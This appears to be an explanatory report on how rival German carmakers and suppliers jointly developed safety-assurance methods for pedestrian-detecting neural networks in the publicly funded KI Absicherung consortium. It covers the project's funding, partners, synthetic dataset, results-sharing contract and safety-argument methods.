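# Precompetitive industry consortia as producers of shared AI assurance methods

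## What precompetitive research and AI assurance are

Precompetitive research is research that rival companies do together on matters where they do not compete, before each builds its own product. AI assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system containing AI is safe enough for a stated use. Over the past decade, competing manufacturers in Germany and France have jointly developed and tried out assurance methods, often with public money, while still competing on their products. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have joint bodies too, and it is unclear whether the manufacturers' approach would suit them.

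### Research shared between rivals

Firms in a precompetitive project pool money, scientists and specialised knowledge, then each tries to commercialise the results on its own. In *The Role of R&D Consortia in Technology Development*, a study for the Canadian government, Kumar and Magun (1995) call such work precompetitive because it concerns generic technologies rather than a particular product.

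Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, describe a fairly clear example of precompetitive research in drug development. In 1999 ten large pharmaceutical firms, which reportedly paid $3 million each, joined two technology companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, to map common single-letter variations in the human genome. The consortium put the map in public databases, gave its members no early access, and barred the academics who did the mapping from patenting it. Members could still patent what they later discovered using the map.

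The line between precompetitive and competitive research is often unclear. Contreras and Vertinsky found no single accepted definition of "pre-competitive" in the pharmaceutical literature, and no US antitrust statute or ruling that recognises the category. The Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) defines it, in typically loose terms, as competitors working together on goals that a group can reach more effectively and that may benefit everyone. In practice companies choose where to draw the line, and they move it. One proposal would have made all drug research up to and including mid-stage clinical trials precompetitive. Where a company draws the line also depends on what it sells, since a research tool that drug companies regard as a common input is its manufacturer's product. Similarly, in AI assurance, a carmaker may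 see a testing tool as shared infrastructure even though selling such tools is a start-up's whole business.

A consortium is a group of organisations that contract to carry out a joint project under common rules on costs and results. A trade association works for the general good of its industry, whereas companies join a consortium for specific benefits to themselves, as Kumar and Magun point out, and so care more about who runs it. A consortium does experiments that a standards committee may later draw on when it negotiates the text of a rule, though the committee works mostly from knowledge its members already have. Consortium partners each do part of the research and have a claim on the results, unlike the parties to a customer-supplier contract, where one side pays and the other delivers.

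### How public money enters

The usual German form is the *Verbundprojekt*, or joint project. At least two partners divide the work, each applies for a grant for its own part, and a ministry pays a share of each partner's costs. The economics ministry (BMWi, renamed BMWK in 2021) has long funded vehicle research this way. Under BMWi's *Neue Fahrzeug- und Systemtechnologien* (2015), funding rules that ran to the end of 2018, companies normally had to bear at least half their own costs. The ministry wanted companies to lead the projects and the projects to last no more than three years, and grant holders had to agree to present their findings at public seminars.

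Its successor rules, BMWK's *DNS der zukunftsfähigen Mobilität* (2024), explicitly use the word "precompetitive" and set lower funding ceilings for work that is closer to a product. The basic ceiling is 50 per cent of costs for industrial research, which seeks new knowledge, and 25 per cent for experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products. Partners can receive 15 percentage points more if they spread their results widely, for instance through publications or open-source software. The ministry caps large companies at 50 per cent, so a large carmaker can only benefit from the bonus on development work.

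The consortium contract settles who may use the results, and the ministry sees it only on request. BMWi's leaflet for applicants, *Merkblatt für Antragsteller/Zuwendungsempfänger zur Zusammenarbeit der Partner von Verbundprojekten* (2015), recommends that each partner be free to use its own results and own the inventions its staff make. Under these principles, all partners may use each other's know-how and inventions without charge during the project and for its purposes. For any other use they have to buy licences at market terms, because taking part gives them no right to free use later. A consortium can therefore share results among its partners without publishing them.

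In the same leaflet, BMWi recommends, for the sake of trust, choosing partners who will not compete with one another later in the value chain. A consortium of rival carmakers does the opposite, so it presumably needs a topic that is not too close to what its members sell. Methods for showing that a neural network is safe looked like such a topic.

### Why a pedestrian detector is hard to assure

A car may use a neural network to mark every pedestrian in its camera images, one image at a time. If the network overlooks somebody, the car may not brake. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview from the car-parts supplier Continental, gives pedestrian detection from single camera or laser-scanner frames as the use case of KI Absicherung, a German automotive project that ran from 2019 to 2022. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative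 Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of assurance as having grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds. Here the claim is roughly that the network overlooks people rarely enough.

Engineers have a settled routine for ordinary software. They write down what the program must do and rate how dangerous a failure would be. They use this rating, called a "safety integrity level", to look up tables of measures for each development step, such as particular kinds of review and test. Then they check the code against the specification.

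The developers get stuck at the start with the pedestrian detector, because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values. People carry umbrellas, push prams and step out from behind vans. So the developers collect images in which humans have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. The resulting network has no line of code that a reviewer could check against a requirement, and there is no complete list of situations to test.

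Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that the standards bodies could simply write new tables for neural networks. The existing standards never state how effective a software measure has to be, so there is no basis for deciding whether a new measure for networks is as good as an old one for code. Learned models also fail too often. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Even the best of those models would fail ten times too often. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for a car, where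 a second sensor can catch some of the camera network's misses, but engineers still have to decide how good the network itself must be.

What counts as failure also differs. A network that misses a pedestrian in snow is running as its developers trained it, so the miss is not a malfunction. Car engineers therefore use one standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctions and another, ISO 21448, for the limits of a function that works as built. In Schwalbe's description of the second case, a triggering event such as snow combines with an underlying weakness of the network, the output is wrong, and the car does something unsafe. Engineers in this field call the underlying weakness a safety concern. Examples include brittleness under small changes to the image, confidence scores that do not match the real chance of error, wrong labels in the data, and real-world conditions that drift away from the training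 images over time.

An assurance method is any procedure, metric, dataset or argument pattern that helps show that a system is acceptably safe. Examples include a monitor that flags unfamiliar images and a test set of rare situations. According to Schwalbe, any method that produces evidence must measure the right thing, engineers must apply it correctly, and it must be known to work. A consortium can probably help most with the last condition, because a company that tries a method only on its own network learns little about whether it works on other companies' networks.

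### Safety arguments and their notation

If no table can prescribe the right measures, the developer has to explain why the measures it chose are enough. A safety argument (also "safety case" or "assurance case") is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Adler and Klaes, its advantage over a checklist is that it makes the reasoning explicit. With a checklist, an auditor can confirm that every document a standard demands is present, but only the people who wrote the standard know why those documents together show that the system is safe.

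A very small safety argument for the pedestrian detector, with invented figures, might run as follows.

- Claim: the network detects pedestrians well enough for the car to drive itself on dry city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.
  - Sub-claim: in those conditions the network overlooks fewer than 2 pedestrians in 1,000.
    - Evidence: a test report on labelled images from such streets.
  - Sub-claim: the car notices when it is leaving those conditions, and stops safely.
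    - Evidence: records of track tests in rain and at dusk.

The dry streets, the daylight and the speed limit make up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Without an ODD, the claim would have to hold under all conditions, and no amount of testing could support that.

Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for breaking a safety claim into sub-claims and linking each to its evidence. Claims appear as "goals" and references to evidence as "solutions". A "strategy" describes how a goal splits into smaller ones, and other elements record assumptions and context, such as the ODD. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community of safety engineers, maintains the standard. The current edition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), added a way to show counter-arguments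 in the diagram.

The two sub-claims above depend on each other, and Kläs and colleagues work out how. Their example is a network that must recognise stop signs, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose the network may miss at most 0.2 per cent of signs, and the developer wants to be 99.99 per cent confident that it meets this limit. In a test on 100,000 images with a stop sign, 0.2 per cent would be 200 misses. To be that confident the result isn't due to a lucky sample, the developer has to see fewer than 149 misses.

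That holds only if the car never leaves its ODD. Let *q* be the share of uses that fall outside it, and *p* the failure rate inside. Nobody can test the outside representatively, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, namely that the network fails there every time. The overall failure rate is then at most

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

If *q* is 0.05 per cent, or one use in 2,000 outside the ODD, the error rate allowed inside the ODD drops by about a quarter, from 0.2 to about 0.15 per cent. The value of *q* is usually based partly on expert estimates, and the test result is meaningful only if the images are representative and the labels correct.

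Kläs and colleagues reviewed previously published safety arguments and found that most relied on test failure rates for quantitative evidence and covered runtime monitors and data quality only qualitatively, if at all. None showed why these elements together met the safety target. A GSN diagram makes such a gap easier to spot but does not close it.

### Where a finding can end up

A consortium may develop a good method that never gets beyond a final report. The other forms it could take differ in how much agreement they need and whom they bind. The descriptions in the middle four rows below follow those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

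| Document | What it contains | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Research report or paper | A project's findings, as its members present them | Nobody |
| ISO Technical Report | Background such as survey data or the state of the art, with no requirements | Nobody |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | A quick answer to an urgent market need, agreed in a working group or an outside organisation; it lasts six years at most | Companies that choose to, or whose customers insist |
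| Technical Specification | Material still under technical development, or on which a full standard is not yet possible | As for a PAS |
| International Standard | Rules, guidelines or test methods with the broadest agreement | As for a PAS, unless a law refers to it |
| Regulation | Legal requirements | Everyone within its scope |

Documents can move along this list. ISO 21448 was published as a PAS in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. A standard can also gain legal weight while remaining voluntary. European machinery law, for example, sets essential safety requirements in general terms, and "harmonised" standards give manufacturers a recognised way to show that they meet them. Adler and Klaes explain that these standards lag behind and cover only conventionally programmed software, so a robot with a learned safety function may fail to reach the market even where it would make work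 safer. A paper is of limited use to a consortium in that position until its content is included in a standard.

For each consortium, the questions are what it produced, where the results went, and what difference they made. The last question is the hardest to answer. BMWi's 2015 rules required companies to show that the grant would have an incentive effect and to propose indicators of success, but companies did both when they applied, before any research had begun. Nobody observes what the same companies would have done without the consortium, so the evidence is mostly indirect, such as a passage in a standard that came from a project, or a tool that firms outside the consortium have adopted.

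## How the KI Absicherung project was organised and what it delivered

KI Absicherung (German for "AI assurance") ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Carmakers, suppliers, technology firms and research institutes worked together on how to show that a neural network that detects pedestrians is safe enough for an automated car. The project had a budget of 41 million euros, of which the German economics ministry paid 19.2 million, according to *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), a press release from Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the science.

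### Origins, money and partners

In 2017, the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a position paper on a "flagship initiative" for autonomous and connected driving, and KI Absicherung was the first of four AI projects to start under it. According to *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, the VDA wanted results that others could easily build on, so the partners had to plan from the start to pass some of them to outsiders. KI Absicherung dealt with single AI functions, while a sister project covered the whole chain of functions in an automated car.

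The government had its own reasons to fund the project. Its AI strategy sets out twelve priority fields, and in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Gimm and Schicktanz (2022) connect the project with two of them: strengthening research and making data easier to get. On data, they argue that German carmakers can stay internationally competitive only if they work together to produce, manage and evaluate driving data. This is the usual argument for precompetitive research, since every carmaker needs the data and none can easily produce enough alone.

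The grant came through the ministry's vehicle research programme and covered 47 per cent of the total budget. Research institutes usually receive a higher rate than companies, so the companies' average rate was probably somewhat lower.

| Type | Partners at the end of the project |
|---|---|
| Carmakers (4) | Volkswagen (leader), Audi, BMW, Opel |
| Suppliers (5) | Bosch, Continental, Elektronische Fahrwerksysteme, Valeo, ZF Friedrichshafen |
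| Technology firms (7) | Automotive Safety Technologies, Intel, Luxoft, Mackevision, Merantix Momentum, QualityMinds, umlaut |
| Research institutes and universities (8) | Fraunhofer IAIS (deputy leader and scientific coordinator), Fraunhofer IKS, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), DLR, FZI, TU Munich, Heidelberg, Wuppertal |

Audi belongs to Volkswagen, so the four carmakers represented three rival groups. The suppliers probably competed at least as strongly, because Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF all sell driver-assistance technology to the same customers.

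Some accounts count more partners than the 24 in the table. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* gives 28, which matches the 24 plus the project office and three external technology companies, BIT Technology Solutions, neurocat and understand.ai. At least two of these companies worked under joint subcontracts, which the partners paid for together. BIT Technology Solutions helped define the interfaces of the data-generation tools. Neurocat delivered methods for finding gaps in test data, recommended tests for object detectors, and evidence on how well individual safety measures worked. The consortium thus bought some assurance methods from specialists and developed others itself.

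The form at the end of Nagel's report lists 27 member organisations, including the suppliers Hella Aglaia and Visteon and the self-driving company Argo AI. These three are missing from Fraunhofer IAIS's June 2022 member list. They most likely left during the project, though neither source gives a reason for their absence.

The partners' contributions also varied widely. Valeo worked in all five subprojects. DLR contributed about ten person-months to a single work package, for a grant of about 156,000 euros, less than one per cent of the public money. Roughly 136,000 euros of the grant paid for staff and 18,000 for DLR's share of the joint project office, so more than a tenth went on coordination.

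### Five subprojects

The planners brought together neural network designers, 3D graphics and animation specialists, and safety engineers, three groups that had until then worked largely apart, according to Nagel. The first of five subprojects built the system to be assured, the second produced the data, the third developed methods, the fourth combined the results in a safety argument, and the fifth managed the other four.

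In the first subproject, partners programmed and trained several kinds of pedestrian detector. Some drew a flat box around each person in a camera image. Others estimated a three-dimensional box, either from the image alone or from the image and distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner). A third group estimated body posture, which helps predict whether somebody is about to step into the road. These detectors, which nobody intended to sell, were shared test objects on which the partners could try out their methods, and so had to represent the state of the art reasonably well.

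The second subproject produced artificial street scenes for training and testing. One of its work packages collected "corner cases", situations where a detector fails although it could have been expected to cope. It also gathered data requests from every other group in the project, ranked them and passed them on to the companies that rendered the images. Other work packages examined how changing the sensor affects a detector, and how to compare datasets of different quality.

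Partners in the third subproject built a toolbox of methods, sorted by how far each reaches into the network. Nagel compares the classes to medical examinations. External methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, much as a doctor looks for symptoms. Introspective methods use the network's internal values, and a further class changes the network itself. The last work package combined methods from the other classes. One partner, the engineering company umlaut, worked on heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. It tried to make them fast enough to monitor a detector while the car is driving. The Munich institute fortiss, which took part but was not one of the 24 listed partners, developed a tool that systematically alters test images to find a network's weak points, as fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes.

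The fourth subproject had to turn all this into a safety argument for the pedestrian detector, with a test strategy and a test plan. It began by formally describing the "input space", everything that can vary in a scene at an urban junction, such as the weather, the light and the people. The second subproject then used that description to determine which images to make.

The fifth subproject handled management, publicity and contact with standards committees. For its work with the committees, it was supposed to pick out relevant results, prepare them for outsiders and run a procedure for releasing them.

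Dividing the work like this created a problem of timing, because each group needed what another had not yet finished. The methods needed trained detectors, the detectors needed data, and the data needed the description of the input space. With only 36 months available, the partners ran almost all the work in parallel, using a matrix of who depended on which result. They had six milestones:

| Month | What had to be ready |
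|---|---|
| 6 | First detectors; first description of the setting and of what the safety argument required |
| 9 | The complete system for rendering images |
| 18 | First versions of the methods in every class |
| 24 | A first derivation of requirements for the detector from the safety goals |
| 32 | All methods implemented, evaluated and documented; the input space described in machine-readable form |
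| 36 | All results |

Nagel reports that Valeo fully met the milestones, but the half-yearly progress notes in the same report are more mixed, mainly because of the data.

### A shared workshop

To compare their methods, the partners needed to run each other's networks on the same images. The first subproject therefore set up a common platform with storage for training and test data, computing power, and tools for managing code. Luxoft supplied and Valeo tested a packaged software environment so that a network trained at one company would run at another. The partners specified common file formats for labels, divided the images into training, validation and test sets, and wrote a script that scored everyone's two-dimensional boxes the same way.

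The project planned to release code every six months. In the first release, after twelve months, developers passed on trained networks with their weights and instructions for use. In later releases, an automatic procedure checked whether each package was complete, whether its licences were in order, and whether the network would run and train. The project also kept a whitelist of code libraries, and soon had to add some that developers needed.

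The data caused more trouble than the code. Mackevision and BIT Technology Solutions each delivered images in batches, or tranches. A common specification for the labels had existed since November 2019 but was still not fully in force in mid-2021, so partners could not simply combine the tranches. Someone had to write repair scripts, and Nagel lists "fixes for fixes" among the things they covered. Some errors could not be repaired. In one Mackevision tranche, the three-dimensional boxes could not be placed correctly on the camera image, and partners who needed pixel-by-pixel labels had to ignore the whole tranche.

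Enough three-dimensional labels arrived only in the first half of 2021, when the project was about two-thirds over. Until then, developers of three-dimensional detectors had trained them on public data. The group that developed methods wanted versions trained on the project's own images, so the partners added an extra release. The fifth tranche of data, which they had reserved for testing only, came shortly after the third release in July 2021, so it was included only in the fourth and last release, in the final half-year. That left suppliers very little time to act on their methods' results on the common test set. Some tasks had no new data even for the last release, so their networks stayed the same.

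Many packages also failed the automatic checks, although other partners were using the same code without difficulty. The project then simplified the procedure so that developers ran their own networks on the test images and uploaded the output, and a central program calculated the scores. The program scored only two networks: SSD, which draws boxes around objects, and DeepLabV3+, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or person. Nagel attributes this to a lack of demand for the others.

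That low demand may mean that partners had little interest in comparing their detectors. A more charitable explanation is that the people developing methods had settled on two widely known networks as test objects and did not need the rest. This fits the project's purpose better, since the detectors were only a means to developing methods. Either way, common scoring covered only a small part of what the first subproject had built.

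The pandemic added a smaller difficulty by limiting travel. The management team had planned about ten in-person meetings a year, but Valeo spent only a quarter of its travel budget, and DLR spent about 2,000 euros on travel in three years. DLR's work package met once in Munich at the start and then talked by telephone every two weeks. Gimm and Schicktanz describe cooperation as close at first, looser in the middle and close again at the end, but they attribute the looser phase to the division of labour, since DLR was analysing its own traffic recordings while the others worked on synthetic images.

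### The synthetic dataset

The partners had good reasons to generate images by computer. People have to label pedestrians in real recordings by hand, European privacy law restricts filming in public, and nobody can stage dangerous situations repeatedly. Public datasets also contain few pedestrians. Nagel counts 4,487 labelled pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes, compared with 28,742 cars. Because there were so few, Valeo used an internal dataset to evaluate one of its detectors. A simulation supplies exact labels automatically, and no member has to share its own test-drive recordings with rivals.

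The project produced the Synthetic Pedestrian Dataset, which Stauner, Blank and colleagues presented in *SynPeDS* (2022) at a symposium on computer science in cars. It contains camera images and, for some of them, matching lidar measurements. The labels give the category of each pixel, distinguish individual people, and include two- and three-dimensional bounding boxes. Some images also have labels for posture and body parts. By late 2021 or early 2022 the project had reached its seventh tranche.

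For assurance, the additional information about each scene is probably more useful than the number of images. It describes the pedestrians and their surroundings, so a tester can check, for example, whether a detector misses people more often in some conditions than in others. The partners designed some scenes to cover particular dimensions of the input space systematically. Stauner and colleagues do not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias, and offer it partly for studying such gaps.

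During the project, DLR found that the early synthetic data contained fewer pedestrians than comparable real datasets. To find a realistic share, DLR evaluated recordings from its research junction in Braunschweig, where between 200,000 and 330,000 road users pass each week. Pedestrians made up 5.2 to 5.8 per cent of them and cyclists 6.1 to 6.5 per cent. DLR also mapped where on the junction people walk, and the consortium took these figures into account when it specified further images from Mackevision.

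Another piece of DLR's work shows how a rare event from real traffic can get into such a dataset.

1. DLR took two weeks of recordings from June 2019, with the paths of about 700,000 road users, and searched them for cars making a forbidden U-turn. It found 408.
2. It then compared each car's path with those of pedestrians and cyclists crossing nearby. The measure was the time between the moments at which the two passed the same spot.
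3. In seven encounters that gap was two seconds or less. In the most critical one the car reached the spot 1.44 seconds after the other person.
4. Together with a partner from RWTH Aachen University, DLR rebuilt this scene at the project's virtual junction and varied the positions, the light, the puddles and the fog, which gave 107 versions.

This convincingly demonstrates that the conversion works, though it covers only one scene. DLR also applied the search to another arm of the same junction and found similar encounters there.

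Valeo contributed a model of a lidar sensor, which Intel helped to program. The model had three settings. One imitated a Valeo product, one was a standard example, and the third let users set the sensor's properties.

Stauner and colleagues came from BMW, Opel, Bosch, ZF, Intel, Accenture, QualityMinds, BIT Technology Solutions and DFKI, so competing companies did agree to publish a joint description. Access for outsiders is less certain. In December 2022 DLR was planning to host the data itself and was still discussing the licence. It is unclear whether a lasting public release followed, because searches for the dataset in 2026 lead to the paper and not to a download page. At least one other group did receive data from KI Absicherung. KI Data Tooling, another of the four AI projects, was given a synthetic dataset and could start work before it had generated any data of its own.

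### The contract and the 147 results

The ministry's usual principles give partners free use of each other's results only within the project, but the VDA wanted the results to be widely used, which required more flexible terms. The partners therefore wrote several levels of confidentiality and permitted use into the consortium contract and applied them to the planned results. Nagel describes the aim as a new model arrangement that would respect the partners' legitimate interest in restricting some results while opening others to third parties. The hope was that other German companies would also build up expertise in AI.

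The partners defined 147 results at the level of work packages, grouped them into larger deliverables, and decided who would receive each deliverable. A partner could then agree to publish a guideline without also agreeing to publish the code of a detector. This was sensible, because under a single rule for the whole project, a firm that feared losing one valuable result might have insisted on keeping all of them secret.

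Nagel's report breaks the 147 results down by form and content:

| Form | Number | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 81 | 37 on requirements, specifications, definitions and the like; 33 on the state of the art, evaluations and guidelines |
| Software | 31 | 17 methods and measures; 6 tools |
| Trained networks | 11 | Pedestrian detectors |
| Data and other content | 14 | 12 sets of synthetic data |
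| IT infrastructure | 10 | Tools and platforms for the project itself |

(The original table has a printed total of 19 for infrastructure, but its rows add up to 10, and only 10 gives the overall sum of 147.)

More than half of the results were documents, and these can be valuable. Everybody can use a shared definition of a corner case or a common label format, and rivals lose little by sharing one. The 14 guidelines and 13 evaluations are also closer than code to what a standards committee can use. But the number 147 is a poor measure of output, because it comes from the project's own plan and a template counts the same as a complete set of rendered scenes.

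The partners also published many scientific papers. An early survey of practical methods for AI safety had 41 authors, many of them from competing partners. Valeo organised three workshops on safe AI for automated driving at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, where many of the consortium's papers appeared. A fourth workshop followed in October 2022.

In 2026 the partners' individual final reports are the easiest of the project's documents to obtain. TIB, the German national library of science and technology, offers several of them free. It added the University of Wuppertal's 38-page report, *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022), to its open repository in March 2026. In April it added Intel's 50-page report, *Individueller Abschlussbericht der Intel Deutschland GmbH im Verbundprojekt KI Absicherung* (Grau, Günther and Hagn,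 2023). Both were more than three years old by then. Readers may download and print them for their own use but may not pass them on, a rather strict condition for reports from a publicly funded project that aimed to spread knowledge.

### What partners planned to do with the results

Each grant holder had to tell the ministry how it would use what it had learned. Nagel and DLR set out two sets of plans, of which Valeo's were the more commercial. In December 2022 Valeo named five product groups that would start to benefit in 2025.

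| Valeo product group | What Valeo planned to carry over |
|---|---|
| Park4U, for parking | Automatic code tests; three-dimensional pedestrian detection from cameras alone |
| Cruise4U, for assisted driving | Knowledge of how to train detectors for distant pedestrians; recognition of unfamiliar weather |
| Drive4U, for automated driving | Pedestrian detection from camera and lidar combined; a network that handles several tasks at once |
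| Scala lidar | Knowledge of how to simulate a lidar's properties in synthetic data |
| Front and surround-view cameras | Experience with networks for several tasks and sensors |

The company planned to pass the hardware findings to its advance development department in 2023 and to the factory in 2024. It planned to send the software results to its parent company in France, which would build them into its existing programs and test them in 2024.

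These are plans, and Valeo had an obvious reason to present them favourably to the ministry that had provided part of the funding. Its estimates of market share and earnings are in a separate report that is not public. The table shows fairly clearly how Valeo separated shared work from competitive work. Valeo's gain from the consortium was largely experience, which each partner could turn into a different product. The safety argument itself is not tied to any of the five product groups.

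DLR had no products to sell. Gimm and Schicktanz planned to use the corner-case methods in further funded projects (including one on motorway traffic), a doctoral thesis, and work that companies might commission. A research institute looks to a consortium for follow-up projects rather than sales, and it has more to gain from publishing than a supplier does.

Nagel argues that the consortium was necessary because many of the topics were only manageable jointly at this scale, and gives the common data and joint subcontracts as examples. A grant holder would be expected to write this under the heading "necessity", so Valeo's spending is perhaps slightly better evidence. The company needed more staff hours than it had planned and paid for the excess itself once the grant was used up. Research projects often overrun, but a firm that saw little value in the work could have done less.

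## How KI Absicherung built and tested its safety argument

The project's safety argument had to lead from an accident, in which an automated car hits somebody, down to test results for one neural network. Safety engineers started from the accident and asked what the network must do to prevent it, while specialists in neural networks started from the known weaknesses of such networks and developed methods against them. Connecting the two lines of work took almost the whole project. In the first half of 2022, the project's last six months, Valeo worked out the scheme that joined them, according to Nagel.

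### From the accident to a requirement

The partners treated the pedestrian detector as one part of an emergency braking system. The network finds people in the camera image, other software works out where they are and where they are heading, and the car brakes if their path crosses its own. The network's safety requirements depend on how the rest of the car uses its output, so the partners first had to agree on an architecture. They started with a workshop in September 2019, followed it with weekly calls, and met for two days that December, partly to decide when a pedestrian counts as relevant. Otherwise the detector would have to find everybody in view, including people far ahead who are walking away from the road.

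The project team then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique that treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers draw a diagram of which component controls which, then work out when giving or omitting each command would be dangerous. The most important "unsafe control action" in the project was failing to brake when a pedestrian is in the zone that is critical at the car's current speed. This zone grows quickly with speed. A car that brakes hard after a delay of one second needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and about 26 metres from 50 km/h.

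A "loss scenario" is a way in which the unsafe action can come about. In the final version of the scheme, the partners described each loss scenario by a triggering event, the weaknesses of the network that contribute to it, the possible consequences, and a requirement that would prevent it. A complete chain might look like this, with invented details from the third step onwards:

1. Hazard: the car hits a pedestrian.
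2. Unsafe control action: the car does not brake although a pedestrian is in the critical zone.
3. Loss scenario: low sun washes out the image. The network is sensitive to brightness and overlooks a person whom it would have found on a cloudy day.
4. Requirement: within a stated range of brightness, the share of relevant pedestrians that the network overlooks may rise only by a stated amount.
5. Metric: the difference between the miss rates on normal and on brightened images.
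6. Test: engineers brighten labelled images in steps, run the network on them and compare the miss rates.

A network that meets the requirement avoids the loss scenario, and the same test result shows that the weakness is under control. Safety engineers and network specialists can therefore use the same evidence.

Writing usable requirements took longer than the partners had planned. Their own list was still provisional in June 2020, so the group looking for metrics started from requirements that Bosch researcher Lydia Gauerhof had published. During 2021 Valeo proposed splitting the project's requirements into "atomic aspects", each describing a single safety property as concretely as possible. Method developers commented on the aspects, and the partners then assigned metrics to each one. Besides ordinary detection scores, they had discussed measures of how much of a person is hidden, of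 image noise, of deliberate attacks on the network, and of how well the data cover the operational design domain.

The argument was too large for one team, so Valeo developed a way to divide it into modules using "safety contracts". Each contract contains the part of the argument that supports one requirement and shows only the resulting guarantee to the levels above. One team can then work on robustness to noise, for example, while the people who write the upper levels rely on its guarantee without following the details. Contracts would also suit a supplier that wants to give a carmaker a guarantee without disclosing how its network works, though Nagel mentions only clarity as a reason for using them.

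### The twelve safety concerns

Schwalbe lists twelve safety concerns, mostly as keywords. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Area | Safety concern | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | Nobody wrote down that people ride e-scooters there, so nobody collected images of them |
| Data | Lack of representativity | The images contain far fewer children than the streets do |
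| Data | Poor labelling quality | Some people in the images have no box, or a box in the wrong place |
| Data | Poor separation of training and test data | Near-identical images are in both sets, so the test score is too good |
| Data | Distributional shift over time | Clothing and vehicles change after the training |
| Data | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Nobody knows whether the network finds a person lying on the road |
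| Network | Unreliable confidence information | The network reports 99 per cent confidence but is wrong one time in ten |
| Network | Brittleness | A little noise makes a person vanish, or a person flickers from one frame to the next |
| Network | Incomprehensible behaviour | Engineers cannot find out why the network overlooked somebody |
| Network | Insufficient plausibility | The network finds a head but no person |
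| Metrics | No safety-relevant metric | A missed person 5 metres ahead counts as much as one 100 metres away |
| Other | Lack of algorithmic efficiency | The network needs too much time, memory or power to run in a car |

Half of the concerns are about data, so a better network would leave many of them untouched.

The project's scheme counts safety concerns among the causal factors of a loss scenario, which connects the list of concerns to the chain that starts from the accident. Because a concern does harm only together with a triggering event, Schwalbe wants engineers to treat every possible combination of the two. This is a lot of work, since twelve concerns and thirty triggering events already give 360 pairs. Many of these are surely irrelevant, but somebody has to justify leaving them out.

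The partners also needed to know which methods might help against each concern. Their 41-author survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) collected what researchers had published. The Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*, a summary by scientists from the project, sorts the methods into eight categories:

- optimising the dataset
- making the network robust against small changes and deliberate attacks
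- explaining its decisions
- estimating its uncertainty
- combining several networks, or several moments in time
- verification and validation
- choosing a better architecture
- compressing the network so that it runs faster

These categories do not match the concerns one to one. Combining predictions over time, for example, helps against brittleness, because a person missed in a single frame is still detected in the frames before and after.

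Addressing a safety concern on average may not be enough. The Lamarr Institute gives the example of a detector that finds every woman and no man, and reports 50 per cent confidence each time. That figure is right across all pedestrians, but it is useless for deciding whether to trust the detector about the person ahead. In the same summary, people who were leading such a project warn that most published methods address only a small part of the concerns, and that a comprehensive solution does not seem imminent.

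### The change of method in 2021

The partners originally planned to build the lower part of the argument from three "proof strategies". One was to show that the data were sufficient, and another that the network met its specification and performed well enough. They tried the approach on a small example, in which a network misclassifies a pedestrian because of pixels outside that person's bounding box. They followed one line of argument down from the top safety goal to a heatmap-based metric that would detect when pixels outside the box had influenced the result.

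In the first half of 2021, the partners decided that concentrating on the three strategies was not promising. Nagel gives no detailed reason, but the data work suggests that the parts of the argument were hard to keep separate. Valeo had developed an argument that the training data were balanced, then found that it could not separate this from the argument that they were complete. The partners stopped work on the strategy about correct implementation, reassigned its staff, and continued the data work in a different form. They also left the heatmap example out of the overall argument, although they had found a place for it, because it was very simplified, dealt with a monitor rather than the detector itself, and relied on a strategy they now considered outdated.

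The replacement was developed through workshops that had started in June 2020. In each workshop, the developers of one method worked with a "safety buddy", a safety engineer who used Goal Structuring Notation to diagram how the method might support a safety claim. Some methods could not yet contribute much. Valeo drew such a diagram for Meta LRP, but the partners left it out because there was still no experimental evidence at the end of 2021 that its argument would work in practice.

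From 2021 onwards, "evidence workstreams" compared several methods that shared a theme, usually one safety concern. There were workstreams on brittleness and on unreliable confidence information, among others. The procedure had four roles:

- The method developer implements a measure against the concern.
- The data engineer checks whether the available data can support a statistically meaningful test.
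- The test engineer designs the test.
- The safety engineer judges whether the result is valid evidence for the argument.

If the measure fails, the group combines it with another or picks the next from a catalogue. Because the group designs the test before the measure is implemented, a developer has less freedom to choose a metric afterwards that makes the measure look good. This seems a clear improvement on the original plan, in which the method experts and the people writing the argument could work for a long time without noticing that their results did not fit together.

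The partners also wrote reusable templates for parts of the argument, which they called safety case patterns. The pattern for representative data requires that every relevant kind of scene appear at least a minimum number of times, and that common and rare kinds be reasonably balanced. It works for training, validation and test data. By the end of the project, the partners had four patterns for data and had worked through two of them, on representativity and fidelity, with specific data. Users of such a pattern must still decide how much overall performance to give up for the sake of rare cases, a question the partners had identified in 2020.

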